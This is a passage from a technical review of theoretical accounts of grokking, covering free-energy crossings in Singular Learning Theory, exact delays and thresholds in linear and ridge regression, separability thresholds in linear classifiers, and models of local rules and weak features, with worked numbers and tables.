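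Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking*, checked estimates of λ on a linear network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a bottleneck of r units. Counting directions gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². Estimates from noisy sampling around the trained weights followed 87.3r − 0.43r², which has the right form but coefficients about 13% too low.

In an invented example, solution A has L = 0.10 and λ = 20, and solution B has L = 0.02 and λ = 60. B fits better but takes up less volume. Their free energies are equal when 0.08·n = 40·ln n, which gives n ≈ 4,170. The posterior puts more weight on A below that n and more on B above it. Around that point, A's share falls from 90% to 10% over about 60 examples.

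Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, found such a crossing in a small network that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions and reconstructs them. Its solutions are regular polygons, with one corner for each input the network represents. The pentagon has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.0687, and the hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. The formula predicts that the posterior shifts from the pentagon to the hexagon at about n = 600. When they sampled the posterior, the shift occurred between 600 and 700.

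### Applying the formula to memorization

This kind of crossing does not carry over directly to grokking, because memorizing and generalizing solutions both have a training loss near zero. Only λ·ln n remains, so the solution with the smaller λ is favored at every n. A data threshold appears only if the memorizing solution's λ grows with n. It does, because each new example that the memorizing solution gets wrong forces the network to a different solution in weight space.

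For Gromov's quadratic network with squared error, one can count the directions by hand. A training set of n pairs specifies np output values. If the labels have no pattern, a network that stores them must typically be able to adjust all np values independently, so λ = np/2, or p/2 per stored pair.

For the rule, λ has an upper bound that doesn't depend on n. The exact construction for an odd prime p uses 3(p − 1) hidden units. Each has 3p weights, but rescaling the hidden weights against the output weights or moving a constant from u to v doesn't change the unit's output, so 3p − 2 directions remain per unit. The remaining units can have output weights of zero, and then only those p weights matter. For p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the total is at most 156·157 + 868·53 = 70,496 directions, and λ is at most half that, or 35,248.

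The free energy of the memorizing solution exceeds that of the generalizing solution at n ≈ 1,330, which is 47% of the 2,809 pairs. Near that size, each additional pair adds 26.5·ln n ≈ 190 to the free energy of the memorizing solution, so the posterior switches to the generalizing solution within a single example.

The estimate is crude. The upper bound on the rule's λ may be well above the true value, which would put the crossing at a smaller n. The formula also assumes that λ stays fixed as n grows, and when λ is proportional to n, the terms it drops grow almost as fast as those it keeps. With 2,048 hidden units, the same count puts the crossing at 84% of the table, because every idle unit adds to the cost of the rule but not to the cost of storage. The mean-field calculation by Rubin and colleagues also predicts that wider networks need more data, whereas in the transformer experiments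 they needed less.

### Whether training follows the ranking

When the free energies of the memorizing and generalizing solutions cross, the preferred solution changes discontinuously only if the two are separate minima, with no mixtures of lower free energy between them. A trained network also changes only if training can get from one minimum to the other in the time available.

The polygons meet the first condition but apparently not the second. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples, more than enough to make the hexagon the preferred solution, and never saw one move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They state that a change in the posterior need not have a matching change during training, because a high barrier or a large distance can separate the two solutions. They conjecture the converse, that each sudden change during training has a matching change in the posterior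 as n grows. In the changes they observed, the loss fell and the estimated λ rose. In grokking, if the generalizing solution is the simpler one, λ instead falls while the training loss hardly changes.

The free energies might still predict how long the change takes. Lakkapragada tested whether the time to generalize depends exponentially on the free-energy difference between the memorizing and the generalizing network, as in the law for the speed of chemical reactions. Of 500 networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 53, 168 generalized. Among these, the time varied with the free-energy difference in the expected direction, but the difference explained little of the variation. On the polygon model, the direction of the trend depended on the method used to detect a change, and Lakkapragada considers that test inconclusive.

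One should expect a weak relation, since reaction speeds depend on the height of the barrier and not on the difference between the two end states. In the worked example, the two states have equal free energy at a = 1, and the wait for a crossing is still of order exp(N·4/27). Lakkapragada lists how to estimate such barriers in real networks as an open problem.

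## Linear regression: an exact delay and a continuous threshold

Training can take a very long time even when there is no barrier to cross. Linear regression has no barriers because its training loss is a single bowl, and it is simple enough that we can calculate the whole course of training. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) did this for a teacher-student model in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*. They found that the grokking delay grows rapidly near a critical number of examples, even though the model has no hidden layer and so cannot learn features.

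### One error vector, two covariance matrices

The teacher has a list T of d weights and labels an input x with T·x. The student has weights S and outputs S·x. Each input consists of d independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The student's mistake on x is D·x, where D = S − T is the error vector.

The test loss is the mean squared mistake over all possible inputs. Since these vary equally in every direction, it is simply |D|². The training loss is the mean over the n training inputs, and a finite sample varies more in some directions than in others. Its covariance matrix describes this. The matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue ν of each is the mean square of the training inputs along it. If Dᵢ is the part of the error vector along eigenvector i, then

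test loss = D₁² + … + D_d²,

training loss = ν₁·D₁² + … + ν_d·D_d².

Both losses measure the same error vector, but the test loss weights it by the covariance matrix of all inputs and the training loss by the training sample's covariance matrix.

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under it, each part of the error shrinks independently,

Dᵢ(t) = Dᵢ(0)·exp(−2η₀νᵢt),

where η₀ is the learning rate and t the number of steps. If the training inputs hardly vary along some direction, ν is small there, so the student corrects its error in that direction slowly. The same small ν hides the error from the training loss, while the test loss counts it in full. The whole delay comes from this.

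Levi and colleagues draw S and T at random so that both losses start at 1, with the error spread evenly over all directions. For large d and n the sums become averages over the eigenvalues:

test loss = average of exp(−4η₀νt),

training loss = average of ν·exp(−4η₀νt).

The eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which depends only on d/n. Apart from possible zeros, they fill the interval from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². With ten examples per input dimension (d/n = 0.1), this interval runs from 0.47 to 1.73, so the student learns all directions at similar speeds. At d/n = 0.9, it runs from 0.0026 to 3.80, and the slowest direction takes over a thousand times as long to learn as the fastest.

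The test loss also falls at a rate of 4η₀ times the training loss, so it falls very slowly once the training loss is tiny. In experiments with d = 1,000 and d/n = 0.1, 0.9 and 1.5, both loss curves matched the calculation with no fitted parameters. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) derives the same pair of sums, one with the factor ν and one without, in a Bayesian setting.

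### The threshold at d/n = 1

When d/n < 1, every eigenvalue is positive, so the training and test losses both go to zero as the student converges to the teacher. When d/n > 1, the n examples cannot span all d directions, and a fraction 1 − n/d of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. The training inputs do not vary along the corresponding directions, so the student keeps its initial error there. The training loss still goes to zero, but the test loss levels off at 1 − n/d.

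The floor is a natural order parameter. It is zero up to d/n = 1 and then grows without a jump, to 0.0099 at d/n = 1.01, 0.09 at 1.1 and 0.5 at 2. The slowest relaxation time, 1/(4η₀(1 − √(d/n))²), diverges at the same point. Both behaviors are typical of a continuous transition. Close to the threshold, the relaxation time is about 1/(η₀(1 − d/n)²), or about a million steps when d/n is 1% from the threshold and η₀ = 0.01.

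Linear regression cannot have a first-order transition, because the training loss has a single minimum below the threshold and one flat valley of equally good minima above it.

### The delay

Levi and colleagues turn regression into a task with right and wrong answers by counting an output as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance ε. The mistakes D·x follow a bell curve whose variance is the loss, so

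accuracy = erf( √(ε / (2·loss)) ),

where erf is the S-shaped function from the mean-field calculation. Accuracy reaches about 95% when the loss has fallen to ε/4. The delay is the time between the moments at which the training loss and the test loss reach this level.

Late in training only the slowest directions still matter, those with ν close to the lower edge (1 − √(d/n))². The training loss carries a factor ν and the test loss does not, so the test loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √(d/n))². Both shrink at the rate 4η₀(1 − √(d/n))². The time the test loss needs to make up the difference is the logarithm of the factor divided by the rate:

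delay ≈ ln( 1/(1 − √(d/n)) ) / ( 2η₀·(1 − √(d/n))² ).

With η₀ = 0.01 and d/n = 0.1, √(d/n) is 0.316, and the delay is 0.380/(0.02 · 0.468) ≈ 41 steps. With d/n = 0.9, the delay is 2.97/(0.02 · 0.00263) ≈ 56,000 steps. Cutting the data from 10 to 1.1 examples per dimension lengthens the delay more than a thousandfold.

The formula is the limit for a very small tolerance, and the limit is slow to arrive. The two averages, solved at ε = 0.001, give the following:

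| d/n | Steps to 95% training accuracy | Steps to 95% test accuracy | Delay | Delay by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 273 | 296 | 23 | 41 |
| 0.9 | 2,400 | 22,900 | 20,500 | 56,000 |
| 1 | 2,700 | 127 million | 127 million | infinite |

At a fixed tolerance ε, the delay is still finite at d/n = 1. It becomes infinite only when the floor exceeds ε/4, which for ε = 0.001 happens at d/n = 1.00025. The point of divergence therefore depends slightly on the tolerance.

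### Accuracy as a source of apparent jumps

The run at d/n = 0.9 looks quite different in the losses and in the accuracies:

| Step | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2,400 | 0.00025 | 0.022 | 95% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.000013 | 0.0025 | 100% | 47% |
| 22,900 | 0.000001 | 0.00025 | 100% | 95% |

By step 2,400, when the student has fitted its training set, the test loss has already fallen by 98%. Test accuracy doesn't reflect this drop because almost all errors still exceed the tolerance. Nothing special happens to the student when its test loss crosses ε/4. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is an artifact of the accuracy definition, not a change from memorizing to understanding.

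The same thing happens to the final accuracy as a function of the amount of data. After unlimited training:

| d/n | Test loss | Accuracy with ε = 0.001 | Accuracy with ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or below | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.001 | 0.001 | 68% | 100% |
| 1.01 | 0.0099 | 25% | 99.9% |
| 1.1 | 0.091 | 8% | 71% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4% | 35% |

With the strict tolerance, having 1% too few examples cuts the final accuracy from 100% to 25%, which looks like a discontinuous transition if this curve is plotted alone. With the loose tolerance, the same students score 99.9%. For any positive ε, accuracy is a continuous function of d/n and falls over a range of d/n about ε wide. It becomes a step only as ε goes to zero, and the loss has no step.

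It is less clear how far this carries over to modular addition. Levi and colleagues point out that accuracy depends only on the loss in their model, which is not true in general. A classifier is right if the correct answer has the highest output, so its loss can rise while its accuracy stays the same. The linear model does show that a steep accuracy curve is poor evidence for a first-order transition. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) studies linear classifiers in which accuracy itself is delayed. In related classifiers, the delay appears near the point where the two classes stop being separable.

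### Outputs, starting weights and weight decay

As the number of outputs increases, the delay first grows and then shrinks. The loss averages over the outputs, so the effective learning rate is η₀ divided by their number, and training is slower. But Levi and colleagues also make the starting weights smaller when there are more outputs, so that the starting loss is 1 divided by the number of outputs. With 1,000 outputs, the loss equals the tolerance of 0.001 before training begins, and with many more, the untrained student counts as nearly perfect. At d/n = 0.9, the delay is longest at about 50 outputs. It shrinks beyond that because of the choice of starting weights and the fixed tolerance.

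Multiplying the student's starting weights by α multiplies both losses by (1 + α²)/2, which has the same effect as a stricter tolerance. The limiting formula for the delay does not contain the tolerance, so the limiting delay stays the same. At a realistic tolerance, the delay grows. With d/n = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, starting weights ten times larger raise it from 20,500 steps to about 36,000. Fitting also slows, from 2,400 steps to about 14,300, so the delay shrinks relative to the fitting time.

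A weight decay of strength γ adds γ/2 to every eigenvalue, which speeds up learning in the slow directions. It also pulls the student away from the teacher, so below the threshold the test loss no longer goes to zero. For small γ, the final loss is proportional to γ²/(1 − d/n)³, which is largest where data are scarce. At d/n = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, a weight decay above roughly 0.0016 keeps the student from ever reaching 95% test accuracy.

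Above the threshold, weight decay acts on the directions that the training inputs miss. In those directions, the student's error is its random starting weight minus the teacher's weight. Weight decay removes the starting weight over a time of order 1/(η₀γ), leaving only the teacher's weight in the error. According to Levi and colleagues' general equation, this cuts the floor exactly in half, because student and teacher start with weights of the same size. If the student starts with weights ten times larger, the floor falls from about 50·(1 − n/d) to ½·(1 − n/d), although the student has learned nothing about the missing directions.

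### Networks with a hidden layer

Levi and colleagues also tested networks with 1,000 inputs, one hidden layer and 5 outputs. If the hidden units are linear and the sum of the squared weights barely changes during training, as in the kernel limit, the loss curves should match those of the single-layer model with a smaller learning rate. Simulations with 50 and 200 linear hidden units agreed with this prediction. A network with 200 units and the S-shaped tanh activation also agreed, although the theory covers tanh networks only in the limit of a very wide layer.

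These checks extend the result to networks that behave like linear models, but we can infer little from them about networks whose hidden weights adapt to the task. Levi and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

### Ridge regression: more inputs than examples

Ridge regression is linear regression with weight decay. With more dimensions than examples, many students fit the training set perfectly. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, describe two stages of training. Gradient flow without weight decay stops at the perfect fit nearest to the starting weights. Weak weight decay then slowly moves the student to the perfect fit with the smallest norm, which they expect to generalize better.

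Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced such a delay with two training examples and four input features, three of them spurious. The student had to start with weights of 0.9 on the spurious features and 0.0005 on the useful one, and they found no grokking without weight decay. Both conditions fit the analysis of d/n > 1. Two examples leave at least two directions unconstrained, so large starting weights on the spurious features remain until weight decay removes them.

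Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking occurs in this regime. Their student is linear in d features, which are fixed functions of the input, and the teacher is linear in the same features. Gradient descent starts from random Gaussian weights of variance s². The theorem assumes that

- the features are bounded, so that the length of the feature list never exceeds a constant b;
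- d exceeds n by a margin that depends on the size of the teacher's weights compared with s², among other things;
- the weight decay γ and the step size η are small enough;
- n is at least a constant times b⁴·|T|⁴/ε², where ε is now the test loss to reach.

Under these conditions, with high probability, the training loss falls below ε early, while the test loss stays above a chosen level c ≥ ε for a long time before eventually falling below ε. The proof bounds when the training loss falls below ε and how long the test loss stays above c.

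The argument splits the student's weights into the part that the training examples can see and the part they cannot. The visible part adapts at a rate set by μ, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the training features' covariance matrix. The invisible part changes only through weight decay, which multiplies it by 1 − ηγ at each step. If t₁ is the last step at which the training loss is still at least ε, and t₂ the first at which the test loss is at most c, then

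t₁ ≤ ln(6b²·|S₀|²/ε) / (2ημ),

t₂ ≥ ln(K) / (4ηγ).

Here S₀ is the student's starting weight vector. K grows with the invisible part of the starting weights and falls with the size of the teacher's weights. The bound on t₁ does not depend on γ, while the bound on t₂ is proportional to 1/γ, so weakening the weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long.

For Gaussian features, Xu and colleagues give a sharper version of the second bound. With their standard settings (n = 100, d = 1,000, s² = 1, η = 1, γ = 0.0001, c = ε = 0.01), the training loss falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, and the test loss stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. Tracking the invisible weights directly gives about 23,000 steps for the test loss, so the bound is within a factor of two. In their simulations, t₂ grew in proportion to 1/γ, and both times grew with the logarithm of s², as the bounds predict.

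The student learns little in these Gaussian runs. The features have variance 1/d and the teacher's weights have length 1, so a student that always outputs zero has a test loss of 1/1,000, a tenth of the 0.01 target. The final student has recovered only about a tenth of the teacher and reaches 0.0009. Nearly all of the improvement comes from losing the random starting weights, which had a test loss of about 1. The same is true of any features that vary equally in all directions, because the theorem's conditions on n and d then force the teacher's outputs to be smaller than the target error. The student can learn something substantial only if the features' variance is concentrated in a few directions, which the theorem also allows.

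Xu and colleagues prove that their condition on n is sufficient for generalization, but not that the student fails with fewer examples, so the proof does not establish a critical number. When d > n, fewer examples lengthen the delay, mostly because the student fits them faster. Reducing n from 100 to 50 lowers the bound on t₁ from about 1,500 steps to 600 but barely changes the bound on t₂. In Power and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, fewer examples lengthened the delay mainly because generalization took longer.

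Xu and colleagues also confirm that the plateau depends on how accuracy is measured. In their runs, the test loss falls smoothly, without a plateau, but the share of inputs with a squared error below a fixed tolerance shows the familiar plateau and late rise. Small two-layer ReLU networks with both layers trained depended on the settings in a qualitatively similar way. The teacher in that experiment was the zero function, so training again only had to remove the effect of the starting weights.

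### Comparison with the six observed features

Linear regression reproduces the critical training-set size and the growth of the delay near it without feature learning or weight decay. As d/n increases from 0.9 to 1, the time to fit the training set rises only from 2,400 to 2,700 steps, while the time to generalize rises from 22,900 steps to 127 million. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, find the same slowdown near d/n = 1 in a classification model that is linear in its inputs.

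Linear regression can explain why a threshold exists, but it puts the threshold in the wrong place for modular addition. A kernel that learns addition modulo p has d = (p − 1)² directions to determine, so its threshold lies at n = (p − 1)², which is 98% of the table for p = 97. Real networks generalize from a much smaller fraction of the table because they learn features, which changes how many directions they have to determine.

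Linear regression also doesn't explain why the change sharpens as the modulus grows. The average final test loss above the threshold is 1 − n/d, so as a function of n/d it has the same kink at every d. Stopping training after a fixed number of steps rounds off the kink, but for large d the amount of rounding depends on the number of steps, not on d.

In linear regression, weight decay raises the data threshold, whereas in Power and colleagues' experiments it reduced the amount of data needed. To reach 95% test accuracy at ε = 0.001 with unlimited training, the student needs about 1.08 examples per dimension at γ = 0.001 and about 1.55 at γ = 0.01. The model also has no hidden units, so it can't be used to study the effect of width.

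The random seed affects the outcome only within a few examples of the threshold. With d = 1,000 and n = 999, the student's error along the single missing direction depends on the seed, and at ε = 0.001 about 38% of seeds end above 95% accuracy. With n = 990, almost none do. Ootani's networks gave mixed outcomes over a far wider range of training set sizes.

Ungrokking occurs in this model if there is weight decay. Suppose a student has learned the teacher and the training set is then cut below d examples. The training loss stays near zero, but weight decay shrinks the weights along the directions that the remaining examples do not cover, and the test loss rises to ½·(1 − n/d). Without weight decay, the student would keep the teacher's weights. The model agrees with the smooth loss of the rule that Varma and colleagues observed. But the final state of their networks depended on whether training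 had begun with the full table, which cannot happen in ridge regression because its loss has exactly one minimum and the student reaches it from any starting point.

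## Classification models: thresholds at separability and at weak signal

The threshold for linear regression is one example per dimension because the student has to match the exact value of every label. A classifier only has to put each example on the right side of a boundary, so it can fit more examples without learning the rule, and its threshold can be higher.

Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, calculate this threshold for a task with two classes, +1 and −1. Along one axis, the points of the two classes sit at +μ and −μ. In d other directions, every point has Gaussian noise of size σ_B, independent of its class. The correct rule is to classify each point by its position on the first axis and ignore the other directions. A linear student trains on n examples with the logistic loss, the standard loss for two classes.

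Multiplying each point by its class label simplifies the task by placing every point at +μ on the first axis and giving every example the same label, while leaving the noise distribution unchanged. After division by μ, the student's output is S·x + b, where x is a vector of pure noise of size σ = σ_B/μ, S holds the weights on the noise, and b is the weight on the first axis, whose coordinate is now always 1. Beck and colleagues choose −1 as the common label, so the rule is to answer −1 every time, and the student is right when its output is negative.

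For negative b, the test accuracy is Φ(|b|/(σ|S|)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. The accuracy approaches 100% only if |b|/|S| grows without limit. But the student can also fit the training set with S alone if all n noise vectors have a negative component along some direction. Such a training set is called separable from the origin.

### How often random points are separable

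In the space of weight vectors S, each training point defines a plane through the origin, and S·x has opposite signs on its two sides. Together, n such planes cut the space into R(n, d) cones, one for each pattern of signs that some S can produce. The other planes cut a newly added plane into R(n−1, d−1) pieces, and each piece splits one cone in two, so

R(n, d) = R(n−1, d) + R(n−1, d−1).

The solution is R(n, d) = 2·[C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, d−1)], where C(n, k) is "n choose k". The noise is symmetric around the origin, so reversing any point changes no probabilities, and all 2ⁿ sign patterns are equally likely to be among the R that occur. The all-negative pattern therefore occurs with probability R(n, d)/2ⁿ, as Wendel proved in 1962. This is also the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads.

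About half of the tosses give heads, so the threshold lies at n = 2d, or d/n = ½. For d = 100, the probability that a training set is separable is 93% at 180 examples, exactly 50% at 200 and 9% at 220. The probability falls from 90% to 10% within about 9% of the threshold on either side for d = 100, and within about 3% for d = 1,000. Curves for different d all pass through 50% at n = 2d and become steeper as d grows, whereas the final-loss curves in linear regression do not.

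### Overfitting forever, or for a very long time

Late in training, the loss on an example is close to exp(S·x + b). Gradient flow with learning rate η then obeys

dS/dt = −(η/n)·e^b·Σ exp(S·x)·x, db/dt = −(η/n)·e^b·Σ exp(S·x),

with sums over the training examples. Both rates contain the factor e^b, which only changes the speed. S therefore follows the same path as it would without b.

With more than 2d examples, the set is almost surely not separable, and Σ exp(S·x) grows in every direction of S. This sum is convex, so it has a single minimum at a finite S_∞, and S converges to that minimum. Meanwhile, |b| keeps growing as ln t, and the accuracy goes to 100%.

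With fewer than 2d examples, the loss keeps falling as S grows without limit along a separating direction. Let M be the margin, the distance from the best separating plane to the closest training point. By a 2018 theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the weights converge in direction to the smallest (S, b) that gives every example an output of −1 or less. For weights of length s along the best separator, this requires M·s + |b| = 1, and s² + b² is smallest at s = M/(1 + M²) and |b| = 1/(1 + M²). The ratio |b|/|S| therefore converges to 1/M, and the accuracy to Φ(1/(σM)).

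For large d, the margin follows from a formula that the physicist Elizabeth Gardner derived in 1988. Close to the threshold it is about 1.25·σ·(d/n − ½). The final accuracies are:

| d/n | Examples per noise direction | Final accuracy, σ = 1 | Final accuracy, σ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.5 | more than 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.52 | 1.92 | 100% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 100% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 99.9% | 55% |
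| 1 | 1 | 98% | 53% |

Accuracy falls continuously from 100%, since M grows from zero. The final test loss jumps from zero to infinity because the student's confidence in its wrong answers grows without bound. This jump doesn't make the transition first-order, because the training loss is convex and so has no second minimum that could trap the student in a metastable state.

The delay occurs just above 2d examples. There the examples are not separable, but a small shift would make them so, and S_∞ is very long. If σ is large, S approaches S_∞ quickly, and the test accuracy improves only as |b| overtakes σ|S_∞|. Since |b| grows as ln t, this takes a time exponential in σ|S_∞|. In runs with 40,000 examples and σ = 5, Beck and colleagues saw a clear delay only when d/n was just below ½. Test accuracy rose from the start in these runs, unlike in Power and colleagues' experiments, but with the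 Adam optimizer, σ = 1 and d/n = 0.495, it first stayed at 50%.

Cutting the training set below 2d examples would eventually make the student lose the rule, even without weight decay, because the final direction doesn't depend on the starting point. This would happen very slowly, because b is by then very negative and the factor e^b slows training.

### Two points on a line

Beck and colleagues reduce the problem to one dimension by keeping only two training points, at −σ and at σ·g, where g = 1 − 2d/n measures the distance from the threshold. For positive g, the points lie on opposite sides of the origin and are not separable. Setting the slope of the summed loss to zero gives

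σ·S_∞ = ln(1/g)/(1 + g),

which diverges as g goes to zero, but only logarithmically.

If σ is so large that S reaches this value at once, then b = −ln(ηt/2). Accuracy reaches 95% when |b| = 1.645·σS_∞, which close to the threshold means

t ≈ (2/η)·g^(−1.645).

For a 99% target, the exponent is 2.33. A measured exponent would therefore depend partly on the accuracy chosen as the criterion for generalization. Test loss gives an even steeper law. It takes about 2·exp((σS_∞)²/2) times as long as the training loss to fall to a small fixed value. This factor is roughly 60,000 at g = 0.01 and 40 billion at g = 0.001.

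These divergences require strong noise as well as closeness to the threshold. Exactly at g = 0, |b| grows as ln t but S only as ln(ln t), so the accuracy still goes to 100%. Solving the equations at g = 0 from zero weights gives 95% accuracy after about 14,000/η steps for σ = 5 and 3 million/η for σ = 20. For σ = 1 there is no delay. Beck and colleagues likewise find that the delay in this model diverges only if g goes to zero and σ to infinity together.

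### Local rules: a gap between the classes

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, assume that a network's earlier layers already produce features on which the two classes are linearly separable with a gap between them. They train only a linear classifier on these features, with squared error and N examples of each class. Their order parameter is the test error and their control parameter is the training time, so their phase transition is the point in training when the test error reaches zero, not a critical number of examples.

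In their first model, each input is one number. Positive examples lie above ε, with a density that falls off as exp(−(x − ε)), and negative examples are their mirror image. The classifier is a movable boundary b, which relaxes to the mean x̄ of all training inputs as

b(t) = x̄ + (b₀ − x̄)·e^(−t).

For b above ε, the test error is ½·(1 − exp(−(b − ε))). It falls linearly to zero as b decreases to the gap ε, so the critical exponent is 1. The boundary moves smoothly through this point, so the kink in the test error comes from how one measures success, as with the accuracies in linear regression.

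Žunkovič and Ilievski give the name grokking probability to the chance that a random training set leads to zero final test error, whether or not there is a delay. Without regularization, this requires |x̄| < ε. With two examples per class the probability is

1 − (1 + 2ε)·e^(−4ε),

or 20% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 0.5. For many examples, x̄ is nearly Gaussian with variance 1/(2N), and the probability becomes erf(ε·√N). With ε = 0.1, it passes 50% at about 23 examples per class and 90% at about 135. A gap ten times narrower needs a hundred times as many examples for both, so the curve keeps its shape and never sharpens into a threshold.

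The delay is

t_G = ln( (x_min − x̄)/(ε − x̄) ),

where x_min is the smallest positive training example. It is long if x̄ lies just inside the gap or if the training examples stay far from it. The first case is rare, since the share of training sets with a delay above t shrinks as e^(−t). In Žunkovič and Ilievski's example, with N = 10, ε = 1 and x̄ = 0.7, x_min is typically about 1.1, and the delay is 0.29, compared with 3.9 to fit the training set. To get a visible plateau, they moved all training examples away from the boundary by 5, which lengthens the delay to 2.9 and shortens the fitting time to 1.3. They state that typical training sets do not show grokking in this model or in the next.

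The second model has D features. Positive examples fill a ball of radius 1 whose centre lies at distance ε > 1 from the origin, and negative examples fill the opposite ball. The classifier is a plane through the origin with weight vector w. Close to success, this plane still cuts a small cap off each ball. If the cap has height h, its base has a radius proportional to √h in D − 1 dimensions, so its volume is proportional to h·h^((D−1)/2). The test error therefore vanishes as

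(t_ε − t)^((D+1)/2),

where t_ε is the time at which it reaches zero. With five features the exponent is 3. If the density of examples diverges at the ball's surface as h^(−ξ), the exponent drops to (D + 1 − 2ξ)/2. The exponent depends on the dimension of the features and on how many examples lie at the edge, not on the size of the training set.

With ordinary weight decay, the probability of success falls exponentially as D grows and rises with N and ε. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights works better. When the balls just touch (ε = 1), this penalty can raise the probability above 90%, while weight decay of any strength gives zero.

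The delays in the ball model have two sources when N is large. The weight along the line between the balls relaxes quickly, at a rate of about ε², and the others slowly, at r = γ + 1/(D + 2), with γ for weight decay. Starts that succeed during the quick relaxation give a spread of delays. All other starts have the same delay,

t_G = ln( ε²/(ε² − 1) )/(2r),

so the distribution is a broad part plus a spike. (The paper prints fourth powers of ε here, but its own conditions for zero training and test error give squares.)

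For a test on an actual rule, Žunkovič and Ilievski used cellular automaton rule 30. Each cell in a row is on or off, and it is on at the next step if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is on, or at least one of the cell and its right neighbour is on. The student multiplies small matrices, one for each cell to the left and right, into a summary of the surroundings, and a linear classifier acts on this summary. Žunkovič and Ilievski drew the matrices at random, kept only those that allowed zero test error, and trained only the classifier, so separability was built into the test. In a larger version with pretrained matrices, one of three example runs had a plateau in test error after the training error reached zero. They describe the ball model's agreement with the measured exponent and delays as qualitative.

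They conclude that grokking follows from the locality of the rule. Locality does create the gap, because a rule that depends on three cells has only eight cases, so no input lies arbitrarily close to the boundary and the test error can reach exactly zero. A perceptron teacher with many inputs, by contrast, has examples arbitrarily close to its boundary, and the error falls only in inverse proportion to the number of examples. However, a gap alone does not produce a delay, as the typical training sets show.

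### One weak feature among many noisy ones

Gning and Dohmatob use data like Beck and colleagues', with one informative (core) feature and d noise features. The core feature is ε·y, where y = ±1 is the label and ε is small, and each noise feature is drawn from a standard Gaussian. This is the same task with σ = 1/ε, but they train with squared error, which requires the noise features to reproduce the labels' numerical values, not only their signs. Without weight decay, this change of loss moves the threshold from n = 2d to n = d.

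Their student is f = u·v·(εy) + w·z, where z contains the noise features and w contains their weights. The core feature εy has weight uv, a product of two trained numbers, as in a tiny two-layer network. The core coefficient θ = εuv is 1 when the student uses the core feature fully and 0 when it doesn't use it at all. Weight decay of strength γ adds a penalty of (γ/2)(u² + v²). For a given positive θ, this penalty is smallest when u = v, where it equals γθ/ε.

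After the best choice of w, the training loss is ½·q·(1 − θ)², where q is the share of the labels that the noise features cannot fit. For weak weight decay and n > d, q ≈ 1 − d/n, since d random features can reproduce a share d/n of n random labels. Minimizing the sum of both terms gives the final coefficient

θ = 1 − γ/(εq),

or zero if this is negative.

With u = v = m, the same sum is, up to a constant,

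(γ − εq)·m² + ½·q·ε²·m⁴.

This is the standard form of a continuous transition, a·m² + b·m⁴ with a = γ − εq. As n grows, a falls below zero and m rises continuously from zero. The critical number of examples is n = d/(1 − γ/ε), which increases with weight decay, as in linear regression. If γ ≥ ε, no amount of data is enough.

The final test accuracy is Φ(θ/|w|), and for weak weight decay |w| = (1 − θ)·√(d/(n − d)). With d = 360 and γ/ε = 0.1:

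| Examples n | q | Core coefficient θ | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0 | 50% |
| 420 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 57% |
| 450 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 69% |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 87% |
| 540 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 95% |
| 600 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 99% |

The student starts to learn the core feature at 400 examples but needs 540 to reach 95% accuracy, so defining the critical training-set size by that accuracy target would overestimate it by 35%. The onset also varies between training sets because q is random. At n = 400, q has a standard deviation of about 0.021, which shifts the onset by about nine examples in either direction.

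### A fast phase and a slow phase

Training starts with a fast phase, in which the noise weights fit the labels while θ hardly moves. For a small starting θ, the training accuracy in this phase reaches Φ(√(d/(n − d))). This is 99.9% at d/n = 0.9 but 84% at d/n = 0.5, so the early fit is nearly perfect only when the number of examples is slightly larger than the number of noise features. The test accuracy stays close to 50%.

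In the slow phase, θ follows a logistic curve, growing at first as exp(2(εq − γ)t), and the noise weights shrink as the core feature comes to dominate. The natural time unit is 1/(2εq), which is 500 for n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01. With a starting θ of 0.1, Gning and Dohmatob's formula gives 95% test accuracy at a time of about 1,900 without weight decay and 2,500 with γ = 0.0001. With γ = 0.001, γ/(εq) equals 1, the onset in the table, and the student never reaches 95% accuracy.

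Their experiments at n = 400 and d = 360 agree with this. Test accuracy reached 95% at the predicted time with no weight decay and with weak weight decay, but not with γ = 0.001. At ε = 0.1, it reached 95% for every weight decay they tried. Without weight decay, the time in units of 1/(2εq) grew in proportion to ln(1/θ₀), where θ₀ is the starting value of θ, under both gradient flow and ordinary gradient descent.

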